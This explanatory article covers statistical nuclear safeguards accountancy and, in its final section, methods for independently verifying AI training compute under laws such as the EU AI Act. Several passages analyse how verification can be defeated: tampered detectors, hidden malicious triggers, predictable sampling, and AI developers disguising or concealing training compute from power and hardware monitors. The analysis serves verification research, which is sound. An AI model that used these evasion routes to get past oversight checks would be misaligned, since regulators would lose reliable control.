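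In this example, the 90 percent interval barely excludes zero. At 95 percent confidence, it would run from −1.2 to 16.8 kg, and the evidence of a loss would no longer be significant. The 95 percent interval for the operator's MUF alone also includes zero, running from −2.2 to 10.6 kg, and according to the IAEA manual, little definite can be said from it about how the true loss compares with either zero or the goal.

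### How the floor grows with throughput

If the mixed-oxide plant doubled its output with the same instruments and the inspector took twice as many samples, the variance from random errors would double. The variance from systematic errors would quadruple, because each systematic error would apply to twice as much plutonium. The floor would rise from 15.1 to about 29 kg. At a plant half the size, it would be about 8 kg, just low enough to meet the goal.

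For a large plant, where systematic errors dominate, the floor is approximately:

M = 3.29 × relative error of the balance × throughput

The next table applies this formula to three amounts of plutonium passing through a plant between inventories.

| Plutonium per balance period | 1% error | 0.3% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 9.9 kg | 3.0 kg | 1.0 kg |
| 1,500 kg | 49 kg | 15 kg | 4.9 kg |
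| 7,500 kg | 247 kg | 74 kg | 25 kg |

The smallest amount is about what the German pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe produced in a year, according to Ehinger and Johnson (2009) in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. The largest is roughly the yearly throughput of Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

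The goal stays at 8 kg because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not depend on the size of the plant. With annual balances, Rokkasho would need a relative error of about 0.03 percent to meet that goal. The IAEA warned in its 1982 manual that the inspector's measurement accuracy would limit the effectiveness of accountancy as plants grew.

### The case against large plutonium plants

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the floor formula to argue that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plants. Lyman (2005) revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Miller used an error of 1 percent, the international standard for reprocessing plants at the time, and calculated a floor of 246 kg, or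 more than 30 significant quantities, for annual balances at Rokkasho.

Before Miller, the IAEA had used the same formula to calculate a plant's "expected accountancy capability", and had set a relaxed goal for large plants on that basis. According to Lyman, the agency's revised criteria of 1991 no longer included the relaxed goal. Some people saw its removal as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman thinks it could also have been a way to conceal how poorly accountancy performed.

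With a 1 percent error, MUF-D at Rokkasho would have a standard deviation of about 75 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then trigger an alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for no loss. That alarm probability alone would deter only an operator whose gain from cheating was less than about a fifteenth of the sanction.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports have done since the September 2001 attacks. This could help at a plant whose floor is only slightly above the goal. It would not help at a plant with a standard deviation of 75 kg, where an inspector who wanted a 95 percent chance of detecting 8 kg would have to accuse an honest operator 94 percent of the time.

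More recent critics still use an error of about 1 percent. Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, writes that the IAEA's measurements are often no more accurate than that, and that 1 percent of a large plant's annual throughput can be much more than a significant quantity. Jones concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not have such plants, partly because a government could simply seize the material.

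A figure of 1 percent may be about right for a single measurement of dissolved spent fuel but too high for a year's total. Suppose the plant uses an X-ray instrument with a random error of 0.8 percent and a systematic error of 0.5 percent, as in the earlier table of target values. The random error largely averages out over hundreds of batches. If the plant measures its plutonium product by titration, with a systematic error of 0.15 percent, the error of the balance is √(0.5² + 0.15²), or about 0.52 percent.

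For 7,500 kg of plutonium, this gives a floor of about 129 kg. If the systematic errors took new, independent values every month, they would partly cancel over the year and the floor would be about 37 kg. Both figures leave out the errors in measuring volumes, waste and inventories. On these assumptions, Miller's 246 kg is too pessimistic for modern instruments, but the conclusion that annual balances can't meet the goal still holds.

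Mixed-oxide plants come closer to a floor of 8 kg. Suppose weighing and titration together give a systematic error of about 0.16 percent on both receipts and finished fuel, and the two errors are independent. The floor for a plant the size of the manual's example is then about 11 kg. To keep the floor at or below 8 kg, the plant could process at most about 1.1 tonnes of plutonium per balance period. This calculation also leaves out scrap and waste, which are harder to measure.

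Measurement error in scrap alone can push the detection floor above the goal. Lyman cites press reports from the 1990s that scrap at Japan's Tokai site contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was impure, and the available detector measured such scrap with an error of 10 to 50 percent. Even at 10 percent, a measurement of 150 kg of plutonium has a standard deviation of 15 kg, which gives a detection floor of 49 kg.

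At a mixed-oxide fuel plant on the same site, MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator had a detector for measuring powder stuck inside the equipment, but its uncertainty was about 15 percent, or 10 kg on an amount that large. Even if all 69 kg was still in the equipment, the IAEA could not have used these measurements to rule out a loss of 8 kg. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

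### Better instruments and more frequent balances

Safeguards specialists generally accept that conventional accountancy is not enough at the largest plants. Ehinger and Johnson, who worked on safeguards for reprocessing, write that the large American plant built at Barnwell in the 1970s already challenged the IAEA's ability to meet its detection goals. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), an IAEA symposium paper, concedes the same about four large plutonium and mixed-oxide plants in Japan. Specialists disagree with the critics mainly about whether other measures can compensate.

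One way to lower the floor is to measure more accurately. Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla (2012), in *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards*, studied a high-resolution X-ray method that could significantly reduce the uncertainty at a reprocessing plant's main input and output tanks. Since the floor is proportional to the error, halving all the systematic errors would roughly halve it, from an estimated 129 kg to about 65 kg at Rokkasho. Reaching 8 kg with annual balances would require systematic errors about 16 times smaller.

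Laboratory specifications can also understate the measurement errors in a plant. Burr and colleagues report that calculations for a gamma-ray method of measuring uranium-235 predicted random errors of about 0.5 to 1 percent, while comparisons of real measurements on drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4 percent. If the true error is three times the predicted one, the amount that can be missing without being detected is also three times as large as predicted.

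Inspectors can also close the balance more often, so that less material passes through the plant between balances. According to Burr and colleagues, large plants do so about every 10 to 30 days. At Rokkasho's planned throughput, about 625 kg of plutonium would pass through in a month. With an error of 0.52 percent, the monthly floor would be about 11 kg, close to the goal.

But twelve tests a year produce more false alarms than one. With a 5 percent false alarm probability each month, a plant with no missing plutonium would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm during the year. Keeping the yearly probability at 5 percent raises the monthly floor to about 14 kg. Errors in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of each month raise the floor further.

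Monthly balances also work much better against a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who took 8 kg in twelve equal portions would remove only 0.67 kg a month. With the stricter monthly limit and independent errors, the chance of an alarm during the year would be about 9 percent. A test of the year's total would have about a 17 percent chance of detecting the theft, but it would come too late for the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss of separated plutonium within a month.

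An accident at the British reprocessing plant Thorp tested how quickly accountancy detects a real loss. According to Lyman, a pipe leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution onto the floor of a sealed cell. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, the company's safeguards department noticed that the plant was measuring less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained. Staff confirmed the leak a month later.

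Both sides can cite this case. Several safety instruments were not working, and the safeguards department noticed the problem before the instruments' operators did. But the loss was about 24 significant quantities, and it took eight months to notice. In 2001, the company and European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as fully operational. After the leak, the company said its accountancy system was meant for overall balances, not for tracking material closer to real time.

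NPPP (2016), a non-proliferation project at the University of Texas, says that experts have discussed better methods for decades. It blames the lack of progress on the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections, governments' concerns about sovereignty, and cost.

### Seals, cameras and continuous monitoring

Inspectors can also watch for the removal itself instead of looking for its effect on the balance. The IAEA glossary calls accountancy a measure of fundamental importance, complemented by seals, cameras and instruments that run without an inspector present. A camera can record someone carrying a can out of a store equally well whether the plant handles 300 kg or 7,500 kg of plutonium a year.

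Seals also reduce how much inspectors have to measure. If an inspector has verified a can and sealed it, an intact seal at the next inspection is evidence that the contents have not changed, so the inspector can reuse the earlier value. Seals are less useful for material moving through pipes and tanks, where inspectors rely more on continuous monitoring.

At the Karlsruhe plant, inspectors copied data from the chart recorders of 25 tanks and used it to check the operator's account of events. The data came from the operator's own instruments, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying many charts consistently would have taken great effort.

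For large plants, the whole system depends heavily on these other measures. Suppose cameras and monitors have a 90 percent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg, and an independent MUF-D test has a 6 percent chance. Together they have a 90.6 percent chance, so the test adds almost nothing. If the operator finds a route that the cameras and monitors don't cover, the chance falls to 6 percent. Inspectors can calculate the MUF-D test's chance of detection from measurement errors, but the chance that a determined operator will find such a route is much harder to estimate.

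Inspectors also need accurate measurements to resolve alarms from seals and cameras. According to the IAEA glossary, a broken seal or a gap in a recording doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and verifying the material itself settles the question. A laboratory can determine how much plutonium is in a sealed can of pure oxide to within a few grams. But for a store with 150 kg of plutonium in impure scrap, measured with an error of 10 percent, the inspector again could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 49 kg.

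## When does the method fail for reasons other than imprecise instruments?

Even with perfect instruments, MUF-D can be zero at a plant where material is missing. The test works only if the inspector can reach the material, measures it independently of the operator, and chooses items the operator could not predict. A dishonest operator may find it easier to break one of these conditions than to hide a loss within measurement error.

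### Material that the inspector never measures

Suppose an inspector verifies a can on Monday and someone empties it on Tuesday. If the inspector reuses Monday's result for the closing inventory, D does not change. A seal prevents this only if the inspector also examines the container and how the seal is attached, as the IAEA glossary says inspectors must. A thief could cut through the bottom of a can and leave the seal intact. For heavy spent fuel containers, inspectors can run a seal between the container and a fixed object so that they don't have to lift the container to look underneath.

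An operator can also present the same material twice. Drums that an inspector counts in one hall in the morning could fill gaps in another hall by the afternoon. Two plants can do the same by lending each other material between inspections, which the glossary calls borrowing. Inspectors respond by using seals and cameras during the inventory and by visiting both plants at the same time or at short notice.

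If material disappears before the inspector first sees it, comparing the shipper's and receiver's records may reveal the loss. This comparison has the same weaknesses as D. The two plants' measurement errors can mask a small loss, and the comparison fails if the plants agree on a false figure.

Some material never enters any record. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium, and its operator could secretly feed in extra uranium and withdraw extra product. Every declared cylinder would hold exactly what its label states, so MUF and D would both be zero. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated how often inspectors would have to visit to notice the extra cylinders. In their example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 percent and needs 19 days to make 75 kg of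 undeclared uranium-235. With 351 days available for this, r random visits have a detection probability of:

1 − (1 − 19/351)ʳ

Thirteen visits are enough for a 50 percent chance. Cameras at the cylinder connection points would show whether the operator removed any cylinders between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival.

Inspectors cannot visit a plant they don't know about. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. To look for secret plants, the IAEA uses tips from national intelligence agencies and analyses traces of nuclear material from surfaces, soil and water.

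### Measurements that are not independent

Systematic errors that the operator and inspector share cancel in D but remain in MUF-D. In the IAEA manual's examples, these errors are small and accidental, and the inspector can allow for them through the V₀ term, but a dishonest operator might create a large one on purpose.

The method can fail when the operator's staff take the samples. If a technician fills the inspector's bottle from a richer drum, even a perfect laboratory will report the wrong value for the drum being checked. Splitting one bottle between the two parties' laboratories does not help. Both analyse the same powder, so their results will agree closely whatever the rest of the drum contains. The inspector needs to choose the container, watch someone take the sample, and keep the bottle under seal until it reaches an independent laboratory.

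A shared standard can have the same effect. Suppose both parties calibrate their instruments for finished fuel with a standard that contains 1 percent less plutonium than its certificate states. Both instruments then read about 1 percent high. At the mixed-oxide plant, both parties would measure 1,470 kg of plutonium in finished fuel as 1,485 kg. The operator could take the 15 kg difference, nearly twice the goal amount, without changing D. A standard from a separate source would expose the error.

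The operator may also have access to the inspector's instruments, which often stay at the plant between visits. The IAEA shares some equipment with operators and states, under written arrangements meant to protect its independence. Specialists look for weaknesses in equipment before the IAEA approves it, and the agency uses cryptographic methods to confirm that data came from the right device. The cryptography protects data after the device has produced them, but a tampered detector can produce false data with a valid signature.

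### Testing a detector for tampering

In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) tried to detect this kind of tampering. A gamma spectrometer counts gamma rays at each energy, and an inspector can identify nuclear material from the resulting spectrum. The researchers ran a detector and a trusted "golden copy" through the same random sequence of settings and compared their spectra. The golden copy stays in the inspector's laboratory, where the operator cannot reach it.

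An earlier version of the test compared a detector only with its own past results. If an inspector thought of a new test after the detector had left the laboratory, there was no trustworthy earlier result for comparison. The golden copy solves this problem, but even two honest detectors differ from each other.

In the experiment, malicious software was active only on Sundays and duplicated each gamma-ray count with a probability of one half. Li and colleagues write that such an attack could hide the removal of half the radioactive material. But a probability of one half raises the count to only 1.5 times its true value on average, which would offset the loss of a third of the material. The software altered a standard function while the program ran, so reading the source code would not have revealed it.

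The researchers used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them dating from 1985 or earlier. For each sequence they recorded 100 spectra of 30 seconds, and randomly varied two electronic settings and the computer's clock. Changing the clock made the software behave as if it were Sunday in about one spectrum in seven. They scored the difference between two spectra as:

score = (1/J) × Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² / (xⱼ + yⱼ)

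Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the two detectors' counts in energy band j, and J is the number of bands. Random variation alone would normally give a score of about 1.

When the researchers compared a detector with its own earlier results, a fixed threshold separated the attacked spectra from the others. No fixed threshold worked across different detectors, because most unattacked spectra scored anywhere from about 3 to 15. But the scores for unattacked spectra followed a curve when plotted against the pulse-width setting, and the attacked spectra scored clearly above it, even when the detectors came from different manufacturers.

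The result is promising, but the researchers picked out the attacks by eye and did not measure how often the method would miss one or wrongly flag an honest operator. They also tested a large distortion, and a subtler one might not stand out from the normal differences. Software with a trigger that the inspector did not think to vary would stay inactive during the test.

Another approach is to build electronics that inspectors can check part by part. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a circuit of about 500 separate parts, each roughly a centimetre in size. An inspector can X-ray them, test them electrically or take some apart, which is much easier than checking the microscopic features of a computer chip. The design leaves the detector, its power supply and its cables unprotected, so an operator could still tamper with the signal before it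 reaches the circuit.

### Choices that the operator can predict

In the store of 200 cans, an inspector who measures 50 at random has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of eight empty cans. If the operator learns in advance which cans will be measured and empties eight of the other 150, the chance is zero.

Partial knowledge of the sample can help the operator almost as much. Suppose the inspector measures every fourth can, starting from a random one of the first four. The sample still has 50 cans, and each can still has a one in four chance of selection. But an operator who knows the pattern can empty eight cans whose positions differ by multiples of four. The inspector then picks either all eight or none, and the chance of detection falls from 90 to 25 percent.

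The method also fails if the operator can change the declaration after seeing the inspector's list. The operator can then correct only the false entries on the list, and the sample will show no sign of falsification while the other false entries remain. The operator therefore has to commit to the figures before the inspector chooses the items, and must not have time to refill those items before they are measured.

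Boyer and colleagues describe a "mailbox" for this purpose, which Brookhaven National Laboratory first proposed in 1984 for an American enrichment plant. Each day, the operator enters the contents of the plant's cylinders into a tamper-resistant computer. The operator also agrees to keep each cylinder on site for a fixed time. Inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice, open the mailbox and measure a sample of that day's cylinders.

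Longer holding times allow fewer visits. For a detection probability of about 50 percent at their example plant, Boyer and colleagues considered these combinations:

| Random inspections per year | Days each cylinder must stay |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

The number of visits multiplied by the holding time is about 200 days in each case. Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 visits, because operators would dislike holding cylinders for a month and the IAEA would dislike travelling to the plant 18 times.

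Operators get much more warning of ordinary inspections. Under the standard safeguards agreements, the IAEA normally announces routine inspections at least 24 hours ahead at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week ahead elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

### Falsifying only some of the items

Inspectors can calculate how much more widely D scatters when only some items are false. Suppose the operator overstates a fraction p of the items by an amount d each, and σ is the random error of one comparison. For a small sample from a large stratum, the random variance of D grows by a factor of:

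1 + p × (1 − p) × d² / σ²

If every item is false by the same amount, p is 1 and the variance doesn't grow. Falsifying half the items by 3.5σ multiplies the variance by about 4, the maximum in the IAEA manual's planning rule. The manual describes this as a reasonable upper bound, but larger falsifications can exceed it. Eight empty cans in the store of 200 multiply the variance by about 12. Under the manual's approach, inspectors use item-by-item tests to find defects that large.

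Allowing for the extra variance can more than double the number of samples needed. In one of the manual's plans for the uranium plant, the inspector needs 37 samples if the variance grows by a factor of 4, but only 15 if it does not grow.

The method can give the wrong answer even with the correct variance, because D may no longer follow a normal distribution. For example, suppose a store has ten cans, each declared to hold 2 kg, but one is empty. The inspector measures five cans, with a random error of 90 g per comparison and no systematic error. If all the declarations were true, D would have a standard deviation of 0.40 kg, so the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm probability is 0.66 kg.

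D is about 4 kg if the sample includes the empty can and about zero otherwise. Its average is 2 kg, the amount actually missing, but D is almost never close to that.

| How the planner calculates | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, variance for an honest store | More than 99.9% |
| Normal distribution, correct variance | 74% |
| Exact calculation | 52.5% |

The exact figure is 52.5 percent, which is the 50 percent chance of picking the empty can plus half of the 5 percent false alarm probability. The 1987 Los Alamos paper *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* warned about this problem. It also showed how to split the variance of MUF-D into three components, so that planners can trace why an inspection is weak against a particular falsification.

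Planners can avoid the error by simulating many possible falsifications instead of relying on a normal curve. Inspectors can also test whether the differences vary more than expected. In one of the manual's examples, the differences for 19 containers of uranium oxide have a standard deviation of 34 g, compared with an expected 27 g. The excess is not significant at the 5 percent level, which would require a standard deviation of about 36 g. With so few containers, the test would detect only fairly large falsifications.

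### Alarms by chance

An inspector who runs enough tests will eventually accuse an honest operator. If twenty independent tests each have a false alarm probability of 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

With a false alarm probability of 1 percent per test, the figure is 18 percent. The IAEA generally chooses a false alarm probability this small to limit the number of false anomalies it has to investigate.

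To keep the total false-alarm probability for all twenty tests at 5 percent, the inspector must lower the probability for each test to about 0.26 percent. This raises the alarm limit from 1.645 to 2.80 standard deviations. At the mixed-oxide plant, the smallest loss that MUF-D can detect with 95 percent probability rises from 15.1 to 20.4 kg.

The tests are often not independent. An uncorrected, badly calibrated scale can cause an alarm in one period after another, so five alarms in a row may all have the same cause. The inspector can still keep the total false-alarm probability at or below 5 percent, however the tests are related, by dividing 5 percent by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each is allowed a false-alarm probability of 0.25 percent.

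### What happens after an alarm

Most alarms may be false even when each test is fairly reliable. Suppose someone takes 8 kg of plutonium in one of every hundred balance periods at plants like the mixed-oxide plant. MUF-D detects such a loss 54 percent of the time and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without one. In 10,000 periods, inspectors would get 54 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in ten would come from a theft.

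The inspector therefore starts by looking for ordinary mistakes, such as a copying error or a wrong calibration. The IAEA glossary warns that discarding unexplained outliers can make measurements look more consistent than they are. If the defect remains after these checks, the inspector can draw a further sample to find out how many other items are affected.

A repeat measurement is most useful if it is made with a different method or by a different laboratory, because it then doesn't share the first measurement's systematic errors.

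The IAEA manual describes three responses to a defective item. Inspectors could check every item in the stratum and correct the records, but this is usually impractical. They could let the plant improve its data before another inspection. Most likely, they would estimate how much the discrepancy changes MUF.

The operator and the state usually have to explain the discrepancy because they know the plant best. They also have the most to gain from a convenient explanation, so inspectors need one they can check. For example, someone can measure a duct that the operator says is holding powder, or the inspector can weigh a known standard on a scale that the operator blames. The IAEA's routine inspections include checking possible causes of MUF and of differences between shippers and receivers. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can consult the state and then seek a special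 inspection, with access to more places or information.

A confirmed shortfall doesn't prove that anyone intended it. A can might hold 200 g less powder than declared because a technician stole some, a clerk copied the wrong weight, or the government ordered a diversion, and the measured difference would be 200 g in each case.

To establish intent, investigators need other evidence, such as who had access to the can, who changed the record and when. Signs of tampering can be ambiguous too. People sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, and Li and colleagues note that an abnormal result in their detector test could be caused by accidental damage or wear. Code that duplicates counts only on Sundays would be much harder to explain as an accident.

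## How could an inspector measure AI training compute independently?

Some laws now impose duties that depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. This number, the training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The developer declares its own training compute, just as the operator of a nuclear plant declares its own nuclear material. To check the declaration, an inspector would need a second measurement that does not depend on what the developer reports.

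### Legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning.

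The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change this date. The Commission can demand information, ask for access to a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers concern documents and models rather than meters in a data centre. Many proposals for independent measurement are meant for future treaties between states.

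### What the law counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and judge the estimate accurate to within 30 percent. The margin applies to the reported figure, so a report of 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within it even if the true amount is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold.

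An inspector also has to know which operations belong in the total. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with these examples:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| All training steps, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
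| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Training a "teacher" model whose answers this one learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Every operation counts equally, whether the chip works with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones.

The items in the right-hand column make independent measurement harder, because an excluded operation occupies a chip just as an included one does. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended against excluding particular techniques for this reason. If two programs share a chip, its usage log does not show how much each used. A developer would have to run excluded work on separate chips to keep the totals apart.

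### One run, estimated in two ways

The first way to estimate training compute starts from the model. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes a token with about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is therefore:

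training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens of text, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose the developer used 25,000 Nvidia A100s, older AI chips that each have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. If they ran for 37 days (3.2 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the total is 25,000 × 3.2 × 10⁶ × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, which is again 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

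The formula based on parameters is good enough for most purposes. In Erben and colleagues' comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6 percent below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods agreed to within a factor of two, even though outsiders had to guess some of the inputs.

But the two methods can disagree even when the developer reports honestly. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. If this recomputation adds 50% to the operations in the hypothetical run, the developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP but the hardware executes 1.5 × 10²⁵.

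That would be fairly high, since repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of a third. Still, if a developer followed the EU's rules and declared 10²⁵, an inspector with a perfect counter would find 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures would be correct, but they would differ by more than the permitted 30 percent.

The same ambiguity affects utilisation. The invented run has a utilisation of 40 percent if only the operations that the model requires count. If recomputation adds half as many operations again, the chips are working at 60 percent of their peak speed. An inspector who puts 60 percent into the hardware formula will get the executed total rather than the declared one.

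### Counting chips and hours

The simplest way for an inspector to measure training compute independently is to visit the data centre, count the chips and find out how long they ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors also install cameras to make sure the chips stay where they are.

The count can be very accurate. Overlooking 100 of the 25,000 chips would change the total by 0.4 percent, and small mistakes about when individual chips were switched off would largely cancel. The large error comes from utilisation, which is much the same for every chip in the run, so errors in estimating it don't cancel. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models. An inspector who knows only that range can say that the invented run took between 0.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and counting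 the chips again would not narrow that estimate.

The operator's logs would narrow the inspector's estimate, but they are part of what the inspector must check. They are also bulky. With 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip.

Chip counts are more useful for showing what an operator cannot have done. At 100 percent utilisation, the 25,000 chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 37 days with 16-bit numbers. The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit integers, which raises the limit to 5 × 10²⁵. A site with 2,500 of these chips would have a limit of 5 × 10²⁴, so it could not have reached 10²⁵ in that time, whatever program it ran. The operator could still have linked it to other sites, so the inspector needs to know about all of them.

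### Counters inside the hardware

The inspector would not have to guess the utilisation if the hardware counted its own operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, monitors the data and instructions that pass, and signs its reports with a secret key. Breaking into the enclosure erases the key.

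The processors could add up their counts and certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total. Random error would hardly matter, because a digital counter doesn't fluctuate as a scale does. But if the counting rule were wrong, for example because it counted one common type of operation twice, every chip would make the same mistake and the errors would add up. The rule would also have to identify recomputation, or the signed total would again be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁵.

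Assigning operations to the right model is a separate problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who says that 80 percent of a data centre is serving users while all of it is training one model. Unusual connections between the chips might reveal this. A long training run described as several unrelated runs, one after another, would be harder to notice. The proposed remedy is a log that tracks FLOP from one piece of work to the next, along with a digital fingerprint of any data that comes in from outside. The log would take up roughly 30 MB for a million separate sources.

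Someone who tampers with the counter could make it sign false figures, as with a radiation detector. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware and policy specialists who still considered protection against well-equipped attackers, possibly including states, an open research problem. The operator's trade secrets need protection too, because a processor with access to all the traffic also has access to the model.

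### Measuring electricity

Every operation uses energy, so an inspector could put a meter on the power supply and estimate the number of operations by dividing the measured energy by the energy per operation. The meter can be outside the chips and out of the operator's control.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well this works on A100 chips. They measured the energy a chip used to multiply large tables of numbers under 60 combinations of number format, memory use and type of data. With 16-bit numbers, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values being multiplied. Across all formats, the range was 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25.

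Suppose the chips in the invented run used 4.5 gigawatt-hours. Even if the inspector knows that they worked with 16-bit numbers, they could have done anywhere from 0.74 × 10²⁵ to 1.47 × 10²⁵ operations with that energy. The test data were chosen to cover a wide range, so ordinary training would probably vary less, but the operator chooses the data. Idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts depending on what the chip had just been doing, which makes a difference of about 0.7 gigawatt-hours over the whole run.

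Random meter error averages out over weeks, but an error in the estimated energy per operation does not, because all the chips are running the same program. Differences between individual chips are smaller. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3 percent, and over thousands of chips such differences would mostly cancel if they were random. A difference between the inspector's test chips and the operator's whole cluster, such as better cooling, would not cancel.

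Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate the most undeclared computation an operator could hide without the energy record ruling it out. They expressed this as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The last column applies their formula to the invented run, leaving out recomputation and assuming that a result for one chip holds for all 25,000.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst case, share of full capacity | Invented run, share of declared compute |
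|---|---|---|
| Energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 | about 280% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | about 75% |
| Also that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as real language-model calculations | 0.071 | about 15% |
| Also that the chips were never cold and idle | 0.059 | about 12% |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. It is an upper limit that real schedules may never reach. The problem is real even if that limit is too pessimistic. The researchers also ran pairs of workloads that used equal energy, though one in each pair contained extra work, up to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

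The lower rows depend on information that inspectors do not have yet. Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the operator's clock speed; otherwise the worst case stays at about 1. The experiment also took its readings from the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the building's supply would include cooling and power-conversion losses, which would make the result less certain.

Power records might at least show whether a data centre is training a model. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power draw a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) compares this rhythm with the fluctuations around it. In the relevant frequency range, the fluctuations from serving users were about 10,000 times stronger than the meter's noise, so a better meter would hardly help.

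### Listening to the network

When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange data constantly. In a common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. After each step, the groups share their corrections to the parameters. A device called a tap, placed on the network cables, could count these exchanges.

If the invented run processes 16 million tokens per step, it needs about 1.04 million steps, or roughly one every three seconds. An inspector who counts the steps can multiply the count by 16 million tokens per step and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token to get 10²⁵ operations.

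Missing a few exchanges would barely change the inspector's total, but a false figure for the tokens per step would change it in proportion. If each step really processed 24 million tokens, the inspector would count the same number of steps, but the run would have used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To check the number of tokens per step, the inspector has to read the traffic as well as count the exchanges.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using taps to capture enough data, including the programs sent to the chips, for trusted computers to compare with the declared work. They list as unsolved the problem of confirming from this traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared. Until someone solves it, inspectors will have no tested error figure for the method.

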